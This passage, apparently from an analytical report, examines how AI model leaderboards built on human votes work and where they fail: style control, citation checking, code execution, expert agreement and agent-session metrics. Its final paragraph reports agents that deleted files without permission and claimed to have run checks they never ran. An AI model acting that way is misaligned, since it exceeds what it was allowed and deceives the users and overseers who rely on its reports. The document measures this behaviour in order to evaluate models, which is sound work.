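Researchers have built graded tests for errors of this kind. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes three of MathArena's newer tests. One uses research-level questions with definite answers, taken from recent papers. Another requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The third uses plausible but false statements, which makes it especially relevant to voting, because a model that "proves" a false statement can seem more helpful than one that objects to it.

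### Combining votes with graded answers

Graded tests have sampling errors too, especially when they contain few problems. One problem on the 30-question AIME changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. Dong and colleagues try to reduce this error by adding comparisons to the graded answers. The model under test first solves each problem, and the researchers grade its answer with a key. It then compares two solutions written by other models. From the problem and that comparison, a separate AI model predicts whether the first answer was right. The estimate of accuracy is

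average of [graded result + typical prediction for the problem − prediction from this comparison]

The typical prediction is the average over many repeated comparisons on the same problem. The two predictions cancel out on average, so they don't bias the estimate. If the prediction is too high when the model does well by luck, subtracting it removes some of that luck.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 15 of the 30 AIME problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 67% of those 15, compared with 83% of all 30. Its adjusted estimate was 71% with one set of comparison solutions and 79% with another. For eight of the ten models, adjusting with either set brought the estimate closer to the model's score on all 30 problems.

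It's not entirely clear why the method works. It can reduce the error only if a comparison contains information about the model's answer that the problem doesn't. When a model solves a problem and judges other solutions in separate runs, good luck in one run shouldn't carry over to the other. Dong and colleagues argue that the two runs are related because the same model does both, but that doesn't fully answer the objection.

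Arena can't use the method directly, because its comparisons come from the tested model instead of voters and it requires many repeated comparisons on each problem. Visitors' votes could still supplement a set of graded battles as a rough predictor of which answer is right. Their benefit depends on the correlation between votes and correctness, which is about 0.3 to 0.5 in the 2025 battles. At that level, even unlimited votes would improve the estimate of two models' accuracy gap only as much as grading about 8% to 30% more battles.

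Grading needs far fewer comparisons than voting to show which model is more accurate. In the example with A at 95% and B at 90%, about 430 graded problems give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance, voting would take 3,300 to 8,400 direct battles on problems with definite answers, even if voters had no preference for either model's style. If 7.9% of prompts are mathematics and 35% of those have a definite answer, Arena would need roughly 120,000 to 300,000 battles between A and B to collect that many.

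Jung and colleagues suggest letting users choose a different measure for each kind of prompt, such as correctness for problems with a definite answer. Arena could publish each model's share of right answers on those problems next to a ranking based only on battles in which both answers were right. In the example, A would lead on correctness and B would lead the ranking, and users could decide how much a clearer explanation matters to them.

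## Length and formatting: adjusting scores for style

In the mathematics example, a mild preference for one model's style canceled the other model's lead in accuracy. Arena tries to separate style from accuracy with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the average vote and removes that amount from the scores. LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model.

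Longer answers win more often on other sites too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking based on votes that people cast during ordinary chats. Answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their opponents and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures alone don't show that voters favor length, since better models may also write longer answers.

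### How the adjustment works

Style control adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + b·z

Here z is a list of differences in style between the two answers, and b gives each difference a weight. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses four features: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For answers A and B, each difference is

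z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), rescaled

Dividing the difference between two counts by their sum makes it relative. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The ratio suits length better than formatting, because an answer with one bold word and an answer with thirty both get a ratio of 1 when compared with an answer that has none.

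The rescaling makes the four weights comparable. In the example below, it divides each ratio by its standard deviation across battles, which is 0.3 for length and 0.5 for the other features. The two answers and the standard deviations are invented, but the weights are LMSYS's 2024 estimates.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Ratio | Rescaled | Weight | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
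| Length in tokens | 600 | 300 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.249 | 0.277 |
| Lists | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The style effects add up to 0.320 in log-odds, or about 56 Arena points in A's favor. Suppose the model behind B has a score 20 points higher, which is 0.115 in log-odds. The log-odds of A winning are then 0.320 − 0.115 = 0.205, a 55% chance. With equal styles, A's chance would be 47%. A less expected result changes the scores more, so style control makes a win for A count for less and a loss count for more.

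Length affects scores far more than the other style features. An answer one standard deviation longer gains 43 Arena points, while the same difference in lists, headers or bold text gains 3 to 5. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent effect of lists comes from length.

Software estimates the weights and the scores together. If model A always wrote twice as much as model B, their battles couldn't show whether A won because of its length or its ability. The evidence about length comes mostly from whether a model wins more often on prompts where its answer is longer than usual for that model. Style control then applies this weight to differences between models. A model whose answers are typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 22 points.

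### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS published the ranks before and after the adjustment, both overall and for hard prompts. It used the older ranking rule, which allowed ties.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
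| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell sharply and the Claude models rose, which matched the complaints that prompted the analysis. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the new order is right, because people's impressions could also be wrong. The adjustment also doesn't favor a whole company's models, since ChatGPT-4o stayed first while GPT-4o-mini dropped.

For questions about images, *VisionArena* (2024) reports that InternVL, Reka Flash and Llava 1.6 lost places in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM gained. Some model-category pairs have fewer than 100 votes, so small changes in rank there mean little.

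### Changes since then

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the style adjustment. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The weight for length hardly changed, at 0.238. Very positive answers had a small advantage (0.029) and negative ones a small disadvantage (−0.043). With the adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

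The weight for emoji was close to zero (−0.004), but voters may still care about them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 46% of voters dislike emoji, and if the others like them about as much, the average effect will be near zero. Style control removes only the average effect, so it can't correct the score of a model that happens to be judged by more of the voters who like its style.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same four kinds of features for its own ranking. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment, so readers can check whether a model's rank depends on it.

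In May 2026, LMArena added two features to its fit to correct for effects unrelated to style. It had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and voters in these battles favored the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length, because position has no effect on an answer's quality, while extra length can improve it.

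### When longer answers are also better

Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is complete. A complete answer beats an incomplete one 70% of the time, and two equally complete answers win equally often. Model A writes a complete answer to 80% of prompts and model B to 40%, independently of each other. Complete answers are always long and incomplete ones always short.

| Answers | Share of battles | A wins |
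|---|---|---|
| A long, B short | 48% | 70% |
| Same length | 44% | 50% |
| A short, B long | 8% | 30% |

Model A wins 58% of all battles against model B, a lead of 56 Arena points that is due entirely to better answers. But A wins exactly half of the battles between answers of the same length. Style control therefore attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores.

Longer answers may win votes because they contain more useful content, or because voters are impressed by length even when it is padding. Both cases can produce the same votes and the same length-adjusted scores. If the adjustment gives two models equal scores, that result is right when the extra length is padding but wrong when it makes the answers better. Collecting more votes can't distinguish the two cases as long as the fit includes only length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the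 example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

Researchers could test whether presentation alone wins votes by showing voters the same content in different lengths or layouts. This would not establish whether the presentation helps the reader. For example, numbered steps in repair instructions may win votes because they look thorough or because they make the repair easier to follow. To find out, researchers would have to test whether readers complete the repair more often with the numbered version.

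Voters in Scale AI's ranking preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but slow models may also give better answers because they reason for longer. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment ranked it too low.

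A lack of Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for formatting, can make a model look worse regardless of the content of its answers. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text on Scale AI's site, and adjusting for Markdown raised it from ninth place to fifth. A programmer who feeds o3's answers into other software can reasonably prefer the adjusted rank, but the original rank could be the better guide for someone who has to read the plain text and may find it harder to use.

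The adjustment can also remove too little. Arena's four original features don't measure how confident or plausible an answer sounds, although Li and colleagues found that plausibility was among the best predictors of votes on mathematical and logical questions. A model that wins votes by sounding confident about wrong answers would keep that advantage. But adding more features creates more cases like model A's. *VisionArena* also fits a version that adjusts for how specific an answer is, and a specific answer is often more useful. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French voting site Compar:IA, warns that an adjusted score "should not be read as pure skill."

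Liu (2026) tried to separate style from ability by looking at closely matched models. Liu trained a program to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 11 features, such as word count and bold text, without using the answers' content. Given a random win and a random loss, the program rated the win higher 65.6% of the time. For models with win rates within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% when predicting from which models were competing.

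Liu's evidence is too weak to support his conclusion that formatting decides battles between evenly matched models and that the top of the leaderboard has become a beauty pageant. He selected these pairs because their win rates were similar, so the models' identities could hardly predict the winner. But two models of equal ability don't give equally good answers to every prompt, and the better answer may also be the better organized one, so some of the 58.5% could reflect content.

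### Whether one weight fits every category

The best value for b may depend on the task. Someone asking for a travel plan may welcome a long answer that would annoy someone asking for a date. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently in its search ranking and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default there. In its analysis of the 2025 votes, which covered only text battles, LMArena also broke the weights down by category and described them as fairly stable over time.

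Using a length weight from the wrong category can change the order of models with close scores. If the true weight for length in mathematics is 0.15 but the fit uses 0.25, a model whose answers are half a standard deviation longer scores about 9 points too low, which is more than the gap between the top two models in Arena's mathematics ranking.

Fitting each category separately avoids this error if there are enough votes. For a rescaled feature and evenly matched models, the weight has a margin of error of about 3.92/√n, where n is the number of decisive votes. The margin is 0.12 for 1,000 votes, which is half the 2024 weight for length, and 0.04 for 10,000 votes. Arena's mathematics category has far more than 10,000 votes.

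The weight for length can still vary among prompts within a category. Suppose it is 0.10 on the 35% of mathematics prompts that have a definite answer and 0.35 on the rest, which gives the category a weight of about 0.26. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer gains 17 points from length on the prompts with definite answers, but the adjustment removes 46, so its adjusted score there is 29 points too low. On the other prompts it is about 15 points too high. The errors cancel over the whole category, but they mislead anyone who needs a model for one kind of problem.

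Adjusting for tone has the same difficulty. In LMArena's 2025 analysis, neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because, as LMArena explains, some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. An average weight for a harsh tone would be wrong for those prompts and for most others.

### Two correct answers, one with backtracking

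Adjusting for style is harder on reasoning tasks, because a habit that looks bad in a single answer can make a model more accurate over many. For example, backtracking, in which a model abandons a step and tries another, makes a solution longer and less tidy but lets the model correct its mistakes.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, tested whether a judge would mark down a correct solution for visible backtracking. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a broader test of language models. For each question, they generated many answers and picked two correct ones, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the better answer in each pair.

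The judge chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with detailed instructions like those companies give to annotators and with a short request to pick the better answer.

No people voted in this experiment, so it's only indirect evidence about how Arena's visitors vote. The answers with backtracking were also longer, so length rather than backtracking may explain the judge's preference. That preference was reasonable for these pairs, because most readers will want the cleaner of two correct solutions, but it becomes a problem when a ranking uses such choices to measure reasoning ability.

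A preference for tidy solutions can then outweigh accuracy, as in the earlier mathematics example, even if no voter picks a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose a careful model that backtracks solves 90% of problems, a direct model solves 80%, and their errors are independent. The careful model gains a net 10 votes per 100 battles from correctness. But if voters prefer the direct style by 60 to 40 in the 72 battles where both are right, the direct model gains a net 14.4 votes from those battles and finishes about 15 Arena points ahead.

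Style control could make this worse. Suppose a solution with backtracking is twice as long as its rival and loses the vote 65 to 35 when both are correct. The votes alone imply a deficit of 108 points. With the 2024 weight for length and the spread assumed earlier, the longer answer should have had a 48-point advantage, so the adjusted deficit is 156 points. A fit based only on such battles would find a smaller or negative weight for length, but a weight estimated mainly from prompts where people like long answers would further lower the score of a careful model that had already lost votes.

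The effect on current rankings may be smaller, because many models now do most of their backtracking before they write the final answer. Scale AI used real voters to compare Claude models with and without extended thinking. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had no clear lead overall, mainly because voters rarely submitted such prompts.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, a voting site could ask visitors to call two correct solutions a tie. The careful model in the example would then lead by 10 votes per 100 battles, but the ranking would no longer reflect which explanation people found clearer.

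## Search, code and data analysis: votes compared with experts and test results

In search, coding and data analysis, as in mathematics, something other than a vote can show which answer is better. A reader can follow a citation to its source, run a program, or ask a specialist to check an analysis. Several voting sites specialize in such tasks, and their votes can be compared with expert judgments, fact-checks or the results of running the code.

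### Search: citations that don't support the claim

In March 2025, Arena added a section for models that search the web before answering. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analyzed the section's first 12,652 votes, covering 13 models. Three experts rejudged a sample of 100 battles. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

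The 68% has a margin of error of 9 percentage points with 100 battles, and leaving out ties widens the margin. If 70 battles remained, the true figure could be between 57% and 79%.

Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy. If voters and experts each pick the better answer with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.80, so voters and experts could each be right 80% of the time. If the experts were always right, voters would be right 68% of the time. Both figures are near the 74% for mathematics, which came from grading the answers. But Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, so some disagreements may not be errors.

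Researchers used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations, to test whether voters care if a citation supports the claim next to it. They then added the citation counts to the Bradley-Terry fit, much as style control adds length. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, or about 50 and 47 Arena points for a typical difference in count between two answers. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

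Miroyan and colleagues' 800 conversations are too few to establish their conclusion that users don't distinguish supporting from irrelevant citations. Each weight has a margin of error of at least 0.14, so if the errors are independent, the weight for supporting citations could be about 0.2 higher than the weight for irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is only a correlation. An answer with many irrelevant citations probably makes many claims, and voters may like it for its detail. An experiment could test this by showing voters the same answer with either the right links or unrelated ones.

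In one test, the team hid citations and entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in Arena's ordinary chat section. The search version won 143 battles, lost 156 and tied 245, so neither was clearly better. For factual lookups, however, voters preferred the search version (p = 0.012). Since they couldn't see citations, they probably noticed more precise or more recent information. Factual lookups were one of eight kinds of prompt tested, so the probability of getting at least one result this strong by chance is higher than 1.2%.

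In the search section, the version without search won 90 battles and lost 126 against other models with search. The gap on factual lookups was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00006), though it reflects other differences between the models as well as the effect of searching.

### Arena's own fact-checks

In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. AI agents with web search estimated the probability that each of more than 2 million claims was true. The claims came from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.

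In search battles, models made nearly ten claims per answer and 89% of the claims were true, so the average answer contained about one false claim. A voter would have to look up about 20 claims to check both answers. At a minute each, that would take 20 minutes, which few visitors are likely to spend on one vote.

The new ranking turns the fact-checks into a second set of battle results. If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities that the claims in answers A and B are true, A's result is

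1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

The constant T makes these results vary about as much as the votes do. The software then finds the scores that minimize

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact-checks

with w set to 25% by default. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model can therefore avoid losing on factuality by making no claims, but it will probably lose votes for being unhelpful.

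Across models, factuality and preference scores were only weakly correlated. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell. Votes alone are therefore a weak indicator of which model makes fewer false claims.

The factuality score weights all claims equally, so an answer with one dangerous error and nine trivial truths scores 90%. The AI agents can also make mistakes. A weak correlation across models doesn't measure how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers. Arena could calculate that figure for each category, because it has votes and fact-checks for the same battles.

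### Running the program before voting

Bugs in a program often become obvious only when it runs. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs both models' programs and lets voters use the results. They can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting. The site shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The ranking covers ten models and uses 4,731 votes. The voters included 15 volunteers recruited for their programming experience.

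It's unclear whether running the code changes how people vote. Zhuo and colleagues left out conversations in which no code ran, so they have no votes for comparison. They could find out by hiding the code's output in a random half of battles.

AI judges provide some indirect evidence. Fifteen models tried to predict the votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with error logs and screenshots as well. Thirteen matched the voters more often with the logs and screenshots, while the accuracy of the other two fell by 8 and 10 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, and that of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 59% to 66%. For prompts that asked for a diagram, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose from 56% to 77%.

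Voters therefore seem to respond to things that are hard to see in the code. Some would probably have voted differently without running it, but running it did not necessarily make their votes more accurate, because a web page can look good in a screenshot and still have a broken payment form.

The effect of running the code on the ranking is just as uncertain. The site's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.50 with WebDev Arena's and 0.43 with that of BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with automatic tests. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The sites also had different voters and prompts, so running the code is only one possible reason for any difference between their rankings.

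The original voters agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Two programmers with more than five years of experience judged 470 of the battles again, without seeing the models' names. They had to run all the code and vote within ten minutes. One agreed with the original voters in 80% of cases and the other in 86%, and the two agreed with each other in 83%, each figure give or take three to four points.

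Most people decided quickly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a web page, game or other interface, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is long enough to notice a blank page or a game that doesn't start, but probably too short to find a security flaw or a calculation that fails for unusual inputs. Experts with a ten-minute limit could miss those too.

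### Data analysis: 31 votes per pair

In data analysis, a model's answer can be a long report. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let users upload a data set, describe a task and compare two complete analyses, including the code and any files. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the average pair had 31 votes. From direct votes alone, the margin of error for such a pair is about 122 Arena points, so one model would have to win about two thirds of the battles to establish a lead. The Bradley-Terry fit also uses votes on the other pairs, which reduces the margin on each model's score to between 35 and 73 points.

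| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,858 | 1,813 to 1,913 | 366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,725 | 1,683 to 1,768 | 551 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,640 | 1,571 to 1,713 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,604 | 1,537 to 1,683 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,481 | 1,448 to 1,519 | 476 |

Claude Opus 5's lead of 133 points has an interval of 73 to 196, so first place is clear despite the small number of votes. The models are much further apart than on Arena's text ranking, with nearly 700 points between first and last. But the votes can't separate third from fourth place, and the models in sixth and seventh place are only 2 points apart. Splitting these votes into ten equal categories would leave about three votes per pair of models in each category.

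Users also choose one of the two models, and the site picks the other. It hides which model wrote which report until after the vote, but a user who chose Claude Opus 5 knows that Claude wrote one of them and may recognize its style.

Sun and colleagues then looked for features associated with winning. The last column below gives the odds ratio for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, with the models and the other features held fixed. An odds ratio of 1.68 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 63%.

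| Feature | Report with more of it wins | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57% | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) |
| Running time | 69% | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) |
| Tables | 69% | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Files | 67% | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) |
| Tool calls | 64% | 1.08 (0.74 to 1.55) |
| Words | 68% | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |
| Pages | 50% | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.14) |

The wordier report won 68% of the time, but word count had no clear benefit once the fit accounted for the other features. More figures, more tables and longer running times were still associated with winning. These preferences could be sensible, because a chart can make a result easier to understand and a longer run may include more checks, but a chart can also make a faulty analysis more convincing.

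Sun and colleagues had three AI judges compare 500 of the report pairs. Each agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 70% of cases, and the AI judges did so in 57%. The judges were more likely than people to choose the report whose model had made more tool calls. The judges' explanations also put more emphasis on validation and statistical support.

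In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (41%), while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. This is weak evidence that voters sometimes put presentation ahead of correctness. The 41% has a margin of 16 points, so the true rate could easily be half. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so they would be expected to vote for it usually. GPT-5.6 Luna may also have favored its own reports, since it was a judge and one of the 12 competing models, and Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

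The rankings from the AI judges' votes had correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 with the human ranking. By a rough calculation, the correlation would be above 0.8 if the rankings differed only because of sampling noise. Replacing voters with AI judges would therefore change the ranking, but nobody can say which ranking is better without human experts or known answers.

### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* recruited its first voters, 102 researchers, from the field it covers. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. They asked questions about scientific literature and compared two models' answers, which included citations. Both models worked from the same 30 retrieved passages, and the site removed most formatting.

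When a second researcher from a similar field judged 400 of the battles, they agreed with the first researcher 82% of the time. Researchers who judged their own battles again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time. In the earlier experiment on repeated comparisons, the ten participants made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days.

The gap between 94% and 82% suggests that most of the disagreement came from differing preferences rather than carelessness. Suppose each vote is a choice between two answers, and each researcher has a settled preference in every battle but sometimes votes against it by mistake. Such mistakes alone would reduce agreement between two researchers to 94%. For agreement to fall to 82%, the two would also need opposite settled preferences in about 14% of battles, which more careful voting wouldn't change.

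*SciArena* had no group of ordinary visitors judging the same answers, so these figures don't show that expertise increases agreement. The graduate students who checked early Arena votes on general prompts agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of cases.

Three of the project's researchers also reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. But they were assessing votes already cast, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful choice than if they had voted first.

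The researchers and Search Arena's visitors have different preferences about citations. The table lists the weights from the Bradley-Terry fits and their approximate values in Arena points.

| Feature | Search Arena | *SciArena* |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (36 points) | 0.039 (7 points) |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 (50 points) | 0.155 (27 points) |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 (47 points) | −0.154 (−27 points) |
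| Longer answer | 0.334 (58 points) | 0.141 (24 points) |

For *SciArena*, the third row also includes citations that contradict the claim. Even so, the change of sign is consistent with researchers noticing when a paper doesn't support a statement about their own field. The sites also differ in other ways. Search Arena's models found their own sources, and its visitors asked about topics from sports news to shopping. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers and ordinary visitors would have to judge the same pairs of answers.

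### Who votes and what they can check

| Site | Voters | What they can inspect | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | Public | Answers and cited pages | 68% with experts |
| BigCodeArena | Public and recruited programmers | Running programs and code | 80% and 86% with experts |
| DSArena | People with their own data | Reports, code and files | Not measured |
| *SciArena* | Mostly trained researchers | Answers and cited papers | 82% between researchers |

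The evidence that votes are reliable is strongest for programs that people can run. Expert programmers repeated a fairly large sample of the voters' comparisons of such programs and usually agreed with them. Voters could also see many of the important failures within seconds, such as a page that doesn't load. This evidence supports rankings for web pages and small games more than rankings for code that has to be secure or easy to maintain.

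There is good evidence that trained researchers vote consistently on scientific questions and mostly agree. That evidence doesn't apply to a science category on a general site, where most voters may not know the field.

There is less evidence for search. One small check found moderate agreement between voters and experts, and voters seem to favor answers with citations without checking the citations closely. Removing votes was less likely to displace the top model in Search Arena than in Chatbot Arena, but a stable ranking can still favor models that make unsupported claims.

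Votes on data analysis have not been checked against the judgments of human experts, which is the most basic test of their reliability. Data analysis may also be the task where answers take longest to check. The average report on DSArena has 3,189 words, so reading the two reports in a comparison at 240 words a minute takes about 27 minutes, before looking at any code. AI judges are a poor substitute for experts here. They agreed with voters about 67% of the time on DSArena. On *SciArena*, the best AI judge agreed with voters only 65% of the time, although the researchers there agreed with each other far more often. Low agreement with AI judges is therefore weak evidence that people voted badly.

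None of the four sites randomly varied who voted or what voters could inspect, so the 68% for search and the 80% to 86% for code could differ because of the voters, the tools, the tasks or the gaps between the models. The expert checks cover a mix of battles, including easy ones between strong and weak models, so they don't show how often voters and experts agree on two models near the top of a category, where most of the uncertain ranks are.

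### Measuring what happens in agent sessions

For longer tasks, Arena has moved away from pairwise votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models by what happens when they act as agents that write files, run commands and search the web for users. Arena started with five measures:

| Measure | What counts as a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as successful |
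| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | The agent quickly recovers from a failed command |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena assigns models to sessions at random. A model's effect on each measure is

average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

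and the "net improvement" in the ranking is the average of its effects on the five measures. Because of the random assignment, a model can't look better just because it gets easier tasks. By August 13, 2026, Arena (2026) had recorded 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models. Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 10.9%.

These measures record details that a vote on two finished answers can miss, such as whether the agent responded to corrections or whether its commands worked. They also don't require anyone to read two long answers. But three of the five still depend on the user's opinion. Someone who doesn't notice a wrong formula in a spreadsheet may mark the task as successful and praise the result. The other two don't depend on the user's opinion, but an agent can run every command without an error and still produce the wrong answer.

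Category rankings need a lot of data here too. In one week in 2026, about 28,000 of the 160,480 tasks were code writing, or about 570 for each of the 49 models if spread evenly. For a single yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 1.3 points, the difference between first and second place on the overall ranking, would take about 19 such weeks. Many tasks also produce no outcome for some measures, because users don't always click a button or correct the agent.

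The ranking also depends on how Arena defines a good outcome. Suppose agent A makes ten mistakes and fixes eight when corrected, while agent B makes two and fixes one. Under the original definition of steerability, A would have scored 80% and B 50%, although B made fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. Arena changed the definition on September 30, 2026, so that getting something right the first time also counts.

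Two weeks later, it replaced bash recovery with a measure of how often commands fail. The old rules had sometimes treated correct tests and empty searches as failures, and they gave no credit to an agent that made no errors. The change shifted many models' scores. An AI judge now decides which commands failed. It may be more accurate than fixed rules, but it introduces errors of its own.

In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Examples include agents that deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. A voter who sees only the final report could easily prefer one that falsely claims its results were checked, but the session's record shows whether the agent ran the check.
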